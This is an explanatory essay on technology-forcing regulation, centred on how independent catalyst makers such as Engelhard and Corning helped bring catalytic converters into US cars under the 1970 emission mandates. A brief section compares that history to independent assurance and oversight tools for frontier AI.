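# Independent suppliers and technology-forcing mandates, from catalytic converters and airbags to AI oversight

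## What technology-forcing mandates are and where suppliers come in

A technology-forcing mandate is a legal standard, with a deadline, that an industry's current products cannot meet. The standard examples are two 1970 requirements for US carmakers that no car then on sale met. Congress ordered carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90 percent by the middle of the decade, and federal safety officials ordered them to protect occupants in a crash without relying on anyone to fasten a seat belt.

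The people who know best whether engineers can meet such a standard, how soon and at what cost work for the firms that must comply with it. A carmaker that reports good progress in its laboratory invites a strict rule, while one that reports failure may win a delay. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) traces the formal version of this problem to a model by the economist Dennis Yao, in which the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how inventive the industry could be. In that model, an industry that decides jointly how much to invest has reason to invest too little.

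An independent supplier is a company that sells what regulated firms need to comply but is not owned by one of them. In the car industry, the main examples are makers of catalysts and airbags. Like the regulated firms, such a company may know a good deal about what is technically possible, and a strict rule may bring it customers.

### Waiting for devices, or forcing them

Under the older, technology-following approach, a rule takes effect only after someone has shown that the necessary devices exist. California regulated car exhaust this way in the early 1960s. According to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009), the state required no exhaust controls until developers had demonstrated at least two devices that reached a set emissions level at reasonable cost. Officials required two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly. They also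 considered a device's durability, its maker's finances, and the maker's capacity to produce and service enough units for most cars.

This gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own work. They didn't have to install anything until two devices had passed, so a carmaker that came forward with a working device would only have brought the obligation closer. By staying quiet, carmakers could put off the obligation until two devices from outside the industry passed.

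Federal law followed the same pattern until 1970. According to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ruling on the carmakers' later request for delay, the Clean Air Act of 1965 and its 1967 successor let officials set limits only in line with existing technology. John Gardner, the cabinet secretary in charge, told Congress in 1967 that the state of the art had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 amendments, went further and argued that Congress should first establish what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for something that looked impossible at the time.

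Definitions of technology-forcing differ in how far ahead of the industry the standard has to be. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) requires only that existing technology cannot meet the standard, and says the purpose is to make the industry bear the costs its products impose on others. The UN climate science panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) describes a milder version, in which a requirement "slightly beyond present-day technological feasibility" takes effect some years after it is announced. The 1970 law went further. Lawmakers knew the technology did not yet exist, as *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* acknowledges; it was published by MECA, the trade body of the companies that make emission controls and so an interested party. The Supreme Court upheld the approach in 1976 in a case about an electric utility,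 according to Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research group.

### Performance standards, deadlines and suspension clauses

A performance standard sets the required result and lets the regulated firm choose how to reach it. For the 1975 model year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated the 90 percent cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles, with or without a catalyst. A technology standard instead specifies the equipment. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that either kind can be technology-forcing, since a regulator can also require a device that nobody has finished developing. A performance standard lets firms look for the cheapest way to comply, which leaves room for an outsider with an idea the regulator has not had.

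In practice, the line between setting a performance standard and requiring a particular technology is blurry. Lee and colleagues cite the observation that a performance standard modelled on a prototype can work as an order for that prototype. The 1970 crash rule limited what could happen to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour frontal collision, but the transportation secretary had made clear in public that he meant airbags. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, was just as open about catalysts. In his April 1973 decision, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), he wrote that he was tightening the carbon monoxide limit for cars shipped to California to "insure that catalysts are used" there. A limit like that comes close to guaranteeing sales for catalyst makers.

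The deadline matters as much as the numerical standard. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare factories for a new model year, and they argued that technology counted as "available" only if it existed when they applied for more time. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the companies' own engineers had admitted they could keep improving a system during those two years. A regulator may therefore project what engineers will achieve by the deadline, but it must give reasons for the projection and may not rely on what the court called a "crystal ball".

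A suspension clause lets the regulator postpone a standard if compliance turns out to be out of reach. The clause in the 1970 law allowed one year only. The EPA had to hold a public hearing, decide within 60 days of an application, and find all of the following before it could grant the delay:

- the public interest or public health required it;
- the companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
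- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available in time;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that it was.

The wording puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which the court thought proper because the carmakers held the data on their own cars. The clause also drew information from other companies. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, treats the hearings of the 1970s as a way for regulators to produce knowledge for themselves and others.

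The first round, in 1972, showed how hard that was. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and reactors. Only one car met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles. The agency therefore estimated emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying each company's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor, with adjustments for leaded fuel and replacement catalysts. In May it refused the delay. The court sent the decision back in February 1973, partly because the factors looked odd. For Ford, the agency had used about 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy had used 2.5. In April Ruckelshaus gave the companies a one-year delay, but set interim limits that required catalysts on cars sold in California, roughly a tenth of the national market.

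The legal argument reflected a disagreement over whether it was worse to wrongly refuse a delay or to wrongly grant one. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, reasoned that the agency could correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the standard later, but could hardly take back a delay once companies had come to rely on it. The judges answered that relaxing the standard late would punish the companies that had prepared. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors on catalysts. If General Motors failed in 1974, the EPA would probably lower the standard to what General Motors could reach, and Ford would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse. By the same logic, a supplier that had built a catalyst factory would be left with an investment that the relaxed standard no longer required.

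### What a supplier can contribute

An independent supplier may do four things under a technology-forcing mandate: prove that the standard is feasible, supply the technology, lobby for the rule, and give one regulated firm a way to comply before its rivals. Accounts of the car industry tend not to distinguish these roles, but evidence that a supplier played one is not evidence that it played the others.

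Proving feasibility means showing, before the regulator decides, that a device meets the standard or soon will. The evidence for this is a test result that the regulator relied on. The 1972 record is mixed. Suppliers ran nearly a quarter of the test cars, but the EPA based its forecast mainly on carmakers' data. General Motors had no test cars with the type of catalyst the EPA preferred, so the agency took General Motors cars with no converter and calculated how they would perform with one from Engelhard, an independent catalyst maker. The durability figures for that converter came mostly from tests that Ford, an Engelhard customer, ran on its own cars.

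Suppliers can prove that a technology works without supplying it for the cars that people buy. In 1964, California approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, but the carmakers used none of them. Suppliers' role can also change over time. In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) studied patents, technical papers and interviews, and concluded that suppliers were important innovators in emission control in the 1970s but that the lead gradually passed to the carmakers.

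Suppliers can give evidence to a regulator without lobbying. The EPA subpoenaed the catalyst makers whose test cars appear in the 1972 record, and handing over data under subpoena is not campaigning. A supplier may prefer not to campaign if the firms asking for delay are also its customers. A supplier is lobbying when it asks for a strict rule of its own accord, though this alone doesn't show that the request changed the outcome.

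Helping a rival works through competition between regulated firms. Regulators often judge whether a stricter limit is feasible by the share of firms that can already meet it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020), so one firm's compliance weakens every other firm's plea. Puller models the incentive as a game in four steps. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in ways to meet it cheaply, the regulator revises the standard in the light of what they achieved, and the firms then compete for customers. Write $\pi_i$ for firm $i$'s profit before research costs, $c_i$ for its unit cost, $I_i$ for its innovation, $x$ for the final standard and $R_i$ for its research spending. Leaving aside ideas that leak from one firm to another, the firm innovates up to the point where

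$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial c_i}\left(\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial I_i}+\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dI_i}\right)+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial c_j}\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dI_i}=R_i'(I_i).$$

In the bracketed term, innovation lowers the firm's own compliance cost but also leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises that cost again. This ratchet effect discourages the firm from innovating. The sum over the other firms has the opposite effect, because a tighter standard also raises rivals' costs, which benefits the innovator. A single firm, or an industry acting as one, faces only the ratchet effect. When firms compete, the gain at rivals' expense can offset it, and Puller finds that a regulator free to revise the standard can then get more clean technology than one that has committed to a standard in advance.

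This model includes the regulator and the regulated firms but no outside supplier, and some of the history fits that. In 1995 Honda announced a petrol engine that would meet a Californian limit which US carmakers had called unrealistically expensive. A Ford spokesperson soon suggested that probably every manufacturer had some vehicles that met it. In Miller and Solomon's account, the outcome did not depend on an independent supplier. Crediting suppliers with this function requires showing that the first firm to comply did so with something it had bought.

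Suppliers may not decide whether a mandate works. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, draws twelve favourable conditions from the research literature. They include credible enforcement, competition within the industry and reliance on performance standards, but not an independent supplier industry. Gerard and Lave compare catalysts, which carmakers adopted within a few years, with airbags, which took nearly twenty years to become compulsory. They attribute the gap to politics and the regulatory process rather than cost or complexity. As Lee and colleagues summarise their account, the EPA was the more credible enforcer because long delays needed an act of Congress, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues object that this account treats the technology as a black box and overlooks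 the joint work of carmakers and suppliers. If Gerard and Lave are right, suppliers may have done all four things and still have mattered less than the threat of enforcement.

### The parallel question about AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators face the same problem with them as with carmakers, because the developers know more than any official about how their systems behave and how well their safeguards work, and they would bear the cost of a stricter rule.

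A strict rule might demand some technology that does not yet exist in reliable form. A person can check a short computer program by reading it, but not a million lines of code or a proof in a field she has never studied. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. In one such method, a second model searches the first model's work for errors and presents them in a form a person can judge.

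Outsiders could sell both AI assurance, which is a service, and oversight tools, which are products. Assurance means assessing AI systems and their developers and reporting the results to others. An assessor that the developer does not own tests a model or audits a company's practices and delivers a finding. An oversight tool is software or a method for testing, monitoring or correcting an AI system's behaviour, such as a program that reads each command an AI agent issues and blocks the dangerous ones. The categories overlap, since an assessor may use testing software that someone else sells. An assessor is like the laboratory that measures whether a car's exhaust meets the limit, and a toolmaker is like the company that makes the converter a failing car needs.

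The catalyst makers sold products, so the first question about AI is whether companies independent of the frontier developers already play a similar role in assurance or oversight tools. They could prove that the technology works, supply it, lobby, or help one developer comply before its rivals. Where they do not, the second question is whether a legal standard beyond the developers' present abilities would create such companies.

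## How catalyst makers showed that emission limits could be met

Catalyst makers first tested the carmakers' claims in California. In 1963 the state legislature voted to require exhaust controls on new cars, starting no later than one year after state officials certified that practical systems existed at a reasonable cost.

### The California certificates of 1964

According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, the carmakers told California in March 1964 that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June, the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board certified four devices, none of them from a carmaker. In August, the carmakers announced that they could install their own devices for the 1966 model year.

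Three of the four certified devices were oxidation converters, each from a chemicals company working with a manufacturer: Universal Oil Products with Arvin Industries, W. R. Grace with Norris Thermador, and American Cyanamid with Walker Manufacturing. The fourth, from American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, was an afterburner, which burned off the pollutants in a flame. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*, a British trade report, said the makers estimated the installed cost at £18 to £43, or roughly $50 to $120 at the time.

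The four teams had applied in 1961 and waited about three years for a decision. To pass, a device had to limit exhaust to 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. The approvals appear in the board's own file, MVPCB's *Resolutions Index*, and in the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers gave the Supreme Court when a group of states sued over smog. The lawyers chose what to reprint, and they included a staff report that makes the evidence look weaker than the certificate does. The board's staff had no adequate data on the afterburner beyond 12,000 miles, no final warranty and no firm figure for the cost to the buyer. They recommended approval anyway, but admitted that they were relying heavily on the applicant and the carmaker to scale up production and correct malfunctions.

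The certificates made controls compulsory on 1966 models, so a carmaker without a device of its own would have to buy one from an outside supplier. Some of the carmakers' engineering was further along than their March answer suggested. Chrysler had applied for approval of its "Cleaner Air Package", a leaner fuel mixture with changes to the spark timing, in July 1963, eight months before the companies named 1967 as the earliest year. Ford applied on 1 September 1964, less than three weeks after the promise, and General Motors and American Motors followed in October. Those three used an engine-driven pump to blow air into the exhaust ports, along with changes to the carburettor and distributor. Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices and the others cost about the same, according to Dexter, so buying from suppliers offered the carmakers no obvious saving.

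The promise did not cover every car. The 1965 part of MVPCB's *Resolutions Index* exempts about 2 percent of American-made vehicles, many of them high-performance models, because the board found no practical way to control their emissions.

The suppliers lost the new-car market and then most of their remaining market. In 1965 the legislature ended the requirement that owners have their exhaust controls serviced each year. The board doubted that the certified devices would still meet the limits after a year without servicing, and in September it suspended the suppliers' new-car certificates until the state made servicing compulsory. The restriction covered only approvals from before 13 July, so it did not apply to the air-pump systems from General Motors, Ford and American Motors, which the board had approved on 14 July.

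Older cars might have offered another market, but the legislature had capped the installed price of devices for them at $65. Louis Fuller, the head of air pollution control in Los Angeles County, told a state hearing in March 1966 that one approved device had cost $85 to $90. He thought Norris Thermador could have met the cap, but said the company was reluctant to put millions of dollars into production because the law required two approved devices and nobody knew what the legislature would do next.

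The suppliers had therefore moved the deadline forward by a model year without selling the carmakers anything. But they had shown less about catalysts than the certificates suggest, because no one ever tried the devices on a fleet of customers' cars. The episode is better evidence about the carmakers' forecasts, which changed within two months of the change in their legal position.

### The antitrust case over joint smog research

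In 1955 the carmakers had set up a joint committee on air pollution under their trade association. In 1957, seven years before the suppliers obtained certificates for oxidation converters, the committee's exhaust researchers reported that these devices were the most promising way to cut hydrocarbons. They warned readers not to expect them on cars soon, listing problems with noise, heat, size, slow warm-up and the lead in petrol, which ruins catalysts.

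In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers over this cooperation. According to the D.C. Circuit, the suit alleged that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The case ended the same year in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves without a trial, so no judge decided whether the allegation was true.

If it was true, a regulator who heard four carmakers name the same earliest date was hearing a single shared opinion. On 12 August 1964, all four companies promised to meet the 1966 date. This is consistent with coordination, but also with an innocent explanation, since the companies faced the same law and the same suppliers' certificates. Either way, because the carmakers sat on a joint committee, their statements about feasibility were not independent checks on one another. An outside supplier's evidence was worth more because the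 supplier had no seat on that committee.

The decree barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel argues that, as a result, nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. When the carmakers asked for a delay in 1972, the EPA had to collect the evidence company by company.

### Engelhard's road tests and Ford's objections

The EPA was at first "moderately optimistic" about the 1975 limits, largely because it expected unleaded petrol to be on general sale by then. It said so in a July 1971 report to Congress, which the carmakers reprinted in their *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum*. Industry estimates of the cost varied widely, from $80 to $600 a car.

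At the April 1972 hearings, the carmakers said the technology was not available for mass production, but several catalyst makers disagreed. Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals said it had run an oxidation converter on the road for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason it would not last the 50,000 miles the law required. This claim is hard to reconcile with the EPA's count of only one test car that met both limits, unless that car was Engelhard's.

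Ford had been developing the converter with Engelhard. According to Dexter, Ford objected that Engelhard's tests used petrol with no lead at all and engine oil that left no ash. Ford said that both made the catalyst last longer and that neither would be on sale in 1975.

The objection about fuel was a fair criticism of the test, but the EPA could regulate fuel. In December 1972 it issued a rule to make petrol with at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974, and it assumed that the average would be 0.03. The oil companies disagreed about whether they could supply petrol with so little lead. Amoco thought a legal maximum of 0.07 would give an effective level of 0.02 to 0.03, while Texaco did not think it could get fuel to service stations below 0.07.

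According to the EPA, one Chrysler test car emitted 1.51 grams of carbon monoxide per mile at 4,000 miles on the cleaner fuel and 1.66 on the dirtier. Multiplying these figures by the EPA's deterioration factors of 1.5 and 1.65 gives about 2.3 and 2.7 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, against a limit of 3.4. If the factors were right, trace lead raised the car's emissions, but not above the limit.

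The EPA had also decided to let carmakers replace the converter once in 50,000 miles. This made Engelhard's first test more relevant, because two converters that each lasted 25,000 miles would be enough. But no carmaker had tested a car with the converter replaced partway through, and the EPA admitted that it could not say precisely how much a new one would help.

When Ruckelshaus refused the delay in May 1972, he also criticised the carmakers for not working closely with their suppliers, which he thought had slowed progress.

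Later that year Engelhard announced that a converter had completed the full 50,000 miles and still met the limits. Ford repeated its points about fuel and oil, and added that Engelhard had not followed the EPA's exact driving cycle (the prescribed pattern of starts, stops and speeds) and that the test was therefore invalid. By then Ford had contracted with Engelhard for up to 60 percent of its converters for the 1975 to 1977 model years. Ford probably would not have ordered on that scale if it had expected the device to fail, although the words "up to" may have allowed it to buy fewer. Engelhard officials said Chrysler had dropped their company as a supplier in retaliation, which Chrysler denied.

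### How the court weighed the suppliers' evidence

The D.C. Circuit sent the refusal back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The court was reviewing a decision made before the 50,000-mile announcement, and it did not settle the dispute between Engelhard and Ford.

The court held that the carmakers' test results met their burden of proof on the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. The EPA then had to show that its forecast was reliable enough to outweigh those results. Supplier evidence came in at this second stage, mostly as part of the forecast.

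The judges questioned the EPA's forecasts on several grounds. The converter data behind the forecast for General Motors showed efficiencies at 50,000 miles of only 21 to 53 percent for hydrocarbons and 47 to 72 percent for carbon monoxide, and the judges could not see how that fitted the agency's forecast that Ford's cars would get cleaner with age. They also questioned a correction for lead that the EPA had worked out from Ford cars alone and then applied to Chrysler's. They doubted that ordinary drivers would pay for the maintenance that the forecast assumed, the same problem that had undone the suppliers' certificates in California.

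The carmakers had also complained that they could not cross-examine witnesses, who included Engelhard's engineers and other sellers of control devices. They could only submit written questions for the hearing panel to ask. The court accepted this as fair given the 60-day deadline for a decision, but left room for cross-examination on a critical point that written questions had failed to clear up.

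How sure the EPA had to be depended on how much harm a mistake would do. The National Academy of Sciences had found that one year's delay would add little to total pollution, because the 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 69 percent compared with uncontrolled cars. The judges weighed this against the jobs and production at risk if the forecast was wrong, and concluded that wrongly refusing a delay would be the worse error. But the D.C. Circuit left the EPA to decide whether to grant a suspension, rather than ordering one itself.

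### The extension of April 1973

The second round of hearings opened on 12 March 1973 and ran for more than two weeks. Every carmaker still denied that catalysts could meet the full 1975 limits in time, but they no longer agreed on what was possible. Chrysler predicted that a large share of converters would fail in customers' cars. Ford and General Motors said that introducing catalysts on a limited scale in 1975 was feasible and desirable, and each proposed California limits that it expected would require catalysts on every car it sold there.

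Other engines could also meet the limits, and in December 1972 the EPA had certified that a Honda engine did so without a catalyst. But Ruckelshaus wrote in his decision, printed by the U.S. Senate, that no participant seriously believed the industry could satisfy demand in 1975 without conventional engines. The decision therefore depended on whether catalysts could bring those engines within the limits.

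He saw three options: require catalysts on all conventional cars, allow another year without them, or require them on some. He chose the last. The interim limits for the year of delay compare with the others as follows, in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Ford's proposal for California, 1975 | 1.2 | 17 | 2.0 |
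| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus thought carmakers could meet the national limits on most models without a catalyst. The California limits were stricter than those Ford had offered. California also required 90 percent of cars off the production line to pass, which made its limits tougher than the same numbers in a federal rule.

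His main reason for the phase-in was his fear that an industry fitting converters to every car at once would run short of parts, machine them inaccurately or assemble them badly. A supplier's road test could not settle that concern, because testing one good converter on one car reveals little about the quality of millions made on a production line. Engelhard's tests had addressed whether a converter could last, but by April 1973 the harder question was how fast the carmakers could learn to install it.

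### How far to believe a supplier

Engelhard stood to gain if the EPA believed it, and Ford stood to gain a year if the EPA did not. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such evidence should move a regulator. Let $W$ mean that a converter will meet the limit for 50,000 miles in ordinary use, $F$ that it will fail, and $E$ the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid F)}.$$

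The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the converter works than if it fails. In an example with invented probabilities, the regulator starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the converter works.

| Evidence | Probability if it works | Probability if it fails | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier says it works, no test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 34% |
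| Supplier's car passes a realistic 50,000-mile test | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 75% |
| Supplier's car passes on favourable fuel, oil and driving cycle | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 46% |
| Supplier runs four realistic tests and reports only a pass | 0.99 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 55% |
| A carmaker concedes that it could use the converter | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 63% |

The supplier's bare claim raises the estimate by only four points, because a supplier with a bad converter would probably make it too. A carmaker's denial is equally weak evidence. If a carmaker would deny feasibility 80 percent of the time when the converter works and 95 percent when it fails, one denial cancels the supplier's claim and returns the regulator's estimate to 30 percent. Four independent denials would lower the estimate from 30 to 18 percent, but four companies repeating an agreed position count as one denial and lower it only to 27 percent,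 which is why the antitrust allegation matters to a regulator.

A road test is much stronger evidence, but Ford's objections show how it can be weakened. With favourable fuel and oil, a poor converter may pass too, so a pass is weaker evidence that the converter is good. The same is true if the supplier tests several cars and publishes the best result. On these numbers, Ford's criticism would justify cutting the estimate from 75 percent to 46, which is still well above the regulator's starting estimate. Ford called the test invalid, but rejecting it entirely would ignore that increase.

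A supplier's willingness to pay for an expensive test can itself be evidence that it expects to pass. If being believed is worth $G$ to a supplier and the test costs $k$, a supplier that expects to pass with probability $p$ will run the test only if $pG>k$. In the table, $p$ is 0.7 for suppliers that privately expect to pass and 0.1 for those that expect to fail, so a test costing between $0.1G$ and $0.7G$ would keep out only the second group. Driving one car for 50,000 miles probably cost far less than a tenth of what a large share of Ford's orders was worth. Engelhard's willingness to run the test was therefore weak evidence that it expected to pass, and the regulator had to look at the result and the test conditions.

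Without a road test, the strongest evidence that a limit can be met is a carmaker's concession that it can, because the concession goes against the company's interest in delay. Ford and General Motors made a qualified concession of this kind in March 1973, when they accepted catalysts for California. They were also asking for a national delay, and General Motors wanted easier certification rules.

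How high the estimate must be before the regulator refuses a delay depends on the costs that the court weighed. If a wrong refusal costs $L_r$ and a wrong grant costs $L_g$, refusing is the better choice when

$$P(W\mid E)>\frac{L_r}{L_r+L_g}.$$

If the two possible errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong refusal is three times as harmful as the other error, the threshold rises to 75 percent, which even the realistic road test only just reaches. A regulator can learn more from a test by setting the conditions itself, as California did when it tested a Volvo under its own procedure in 1976. A poor converter is less likely to pass if officials set the fuel, oil, driving cycle and number of cars in advance and see every result.

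## How the catalytic converter got from suppliers into cars

When Ruckelshaus set the interim limits in April 1973, the carmakers had about 17 months before the 1975 models went on sale. Engelhard's road tests suggested that a converter could last, but nobody had made converters by the million. A glassmaker, a handful of chemicals and precious-metals companies, and General Motors took on that work.

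### The honeycomb, the catalyst and the fuel

An oxidation converter is a metal can in the exhaust pipe. Inside it, a ceramic support carries a thin layer of catalyst, typically platinum or platinum with palladium. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen on the catalyst's surface to form water and carbon dioxide.

Engelhard had made converters for forklift trucks, which can fill mines and warehouses with carbon monoxide, but the 3M honeycomb that held the catalyst soon crumbled in car exhaust. According to *Doing The Impossible*, an Invention & Technology magazine history that relies heavily on the engineers' own memories, the replacement came from Corning Glass Works, which had never worked on catalysts. Corning was developing a ceramic heat exchanger for turbine engines, and at a meeting about it, car-industry representatives asked whether the same cellular structure could hold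 a catalyst.

Rodney Bagley, a Corning engineer, proposed extruding the honeycomb by pushing a soft, clay-like mixture through a metal die. Most of his colleagues thought this was impossible. The honeycomb needed hundreds of channels per square inch, and welding such a fine die would have taken far too long. Bagley instead cut his die from a solid block, with wide round holes on one side that fed the mixture into a grid of thin slots on the other. He applied for a patent in November 1971.

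The honeycomb also had to withstand sudden heat. After a cold start, exhaust reaches 750°F (about 400°C) within 30 seconds, so the middle of the honeycomb expands while the outside is still cool, and the block can crack. Corning chose cordierite, a magnesium aluminium silicate that expands fairly little, but two honeycombs from the same recipe could give quite different results. Late in 1972, Ron Lewis, a Corning mineralogist, worked out why. When heated, cordierite's needle-shaped crystals get fatter but hardly any longer. If most of the needles lay along the channels, they swelled into the empty space and did no damage. The alignment depended on flat plates of clay in the raw mixture, and Corning got consistently good results once it bought clay with the plates already separated.

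Corning had started building a factory before it solved this problem. The company normally took about 17 years to bring a complex product from basic research to mass production, but this time it had two or three. Ford and Chrysler were counting on the honeycombs, so a failure could have shut down their production lines. First-year sales came to more than $100 million.

*Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) gives a different account, in which Corning licensed the extrusion method from the British chemicals company ICI. The paper relies on interviews with Gary Acres, who led catalyst research at Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals firm. In both accounts, the honeycomb came from outside the car industry.

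Corning gave up its own catalyst research and made the honeycomb support, while Engelhard developed the catalyst. Engelhard's chemists deposited fine droplets of platinum on alumina so porous that one gram has a surface of about 150 square metres, then dipped the honeycomb in a slurry of the coated particles. They had tried cheaper metals such as copper and iron, but sulphur poisoned them and their particles clumped in the heat. Ford let Engelhard use a test track, and the road programme grew from 26 cars to 400.

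Engelhard also claimed a patent on the basic combination of honeycomb, alumina and platinum, which could have shut out its competitors. Johnson Matthey, which operated in the United States through its subsidiary Matthey Bishop, challenged the patent, arguing that others had already published the idea. According to Tao and colleagues, Engelhard ended the dispute by granting free licences to Johnson Matthey and others.

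Leaded petrol would have ruined all of these converters, because lead forms an alloy with platinum and stops oxygen from bonding to it. In one Californian test on leaded fuel, an experimental converter survived only 12,000 miles. Refiners added lead to stop engines from knocking, and catalyst makers had no power to make them give it up. The EPA's fuel rule of December 1972 gave the suppliers the unleaded petrol they needed. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes the change as a negotiation between the federal government, the oil industry and the car industry that satisfied none of them.

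### Who bought what for 1975

The four large US carmakers got their converters in different ways, as Dexter reports from company accounts and the trade press:

| Carmaker | Share of 1975 cars with a converter | Where the converter or catalyst came from |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 100% | Built its own converters, with Engelhard as a supplier |
| Chrysler | 75% | UOP (Universal Oil Products), sole supplier |
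| Ford | 70% | Engelhard and Matthey Bishop |
| American Motors | about 33% | Complete converters from General Motors |

Engelhard also had contracts with six foreign carmakers, including Volvo, Nissan and Daimler-Benz. The converter added $110 to the price of a car. Most American Motors cars were light enough to meet the emissions standards without one. Some small General Motors cars were too, but General Motors fitted them with converters anyway.

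General Motors put its catalyst on loose alumina pellets rather than a honeycomb. Owners could replace worn pellets without buying a new housing, but the pellets obstructed the exhaust and tended to break up. The company later switched to the honeycomb. Its AC Spark Plug division built its ten-millionth converter on 14 July 1976, less than two years after the first 1975 models went on sale. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*, credits General Motors with the first practical catalytic converter. The museum received the converter as a gift from a General Motors division.

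### General Motors defends the converter

Ford and Chrysler objected to the interim limits and asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors testified against the freeze. Its officials said that converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to cover their price, which they put at $150. Because a converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency instead of cutting emissions by tuning it in ways that wasted fuel.

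General Motors badly needed the fuel saving because its 1974 cars averaged 12.0 miles per gallon, the worst of any US maker. According to EPA figures in Dexter's study, its average rose to 15.4 in 1975, a gain of 28 percent. Chrysler's average rose by 13 percent and American Motors' by 16 percent. Ford's fell by 8 percent, even though it had put converters on 70 percent of its cars. The converter made better fuel economy possible but didn't guarantee it, and changes in the mix of models sold could also have affected these averages.

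General Motors also had an investment in the converter to defend. One observer estimated in 1975 that the company had spent about $215 million developing it, and *Business Week* reported that the company planned to put converters on some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits. By then General Motors had much the same interest in a strict rule as a supplier did. Congress left the interim limits in place.

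Soon afterwards, health scientists at the EPA feared that converters would turn sulphur in petrol into a mist of sulphuric acid. Early in 1975 Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus, cited this concern when he postponed the full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits from 1977 to 1978, but the danger never materialised.

### Why a three-way converter needs a precise mixture

An oxidation converter does nothing about nitrogen oxides. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide become harmless by gaining oxygen, but nitrogen oxides have to lose it. A three-way converter does both at once by letting the pollutants react with each other as well as with the remaining oxygen. For carbon monoxide, the two main reactions are

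$$2\,\mathrm{CO}+\mathrm{O_2}\rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{CO_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\mathrm{CO}+2\,\mathrm{NO}\rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{CO_2}+\mathrm{N_2}.$$

Both reactions use up carbon monoxide, so the amount of spare oxygen in the exhaust matters a great deal. Engineers describe the mixture by the ratio

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{actual air-fuel ratio}}{\text{chemically balanced air-fuel ratio}},$$

where the balanced ratio is about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel by weight. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the exhaust contains spare oxygen, which reacts with the carbon monoxide first and leaves the nitrogen oxides largely intact. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the nitrogen oxides give up their oxygen, but there isn't enough to deal with all the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The converter removes all the pollutants efficiently only in a narrow band around $\lambda=1$.

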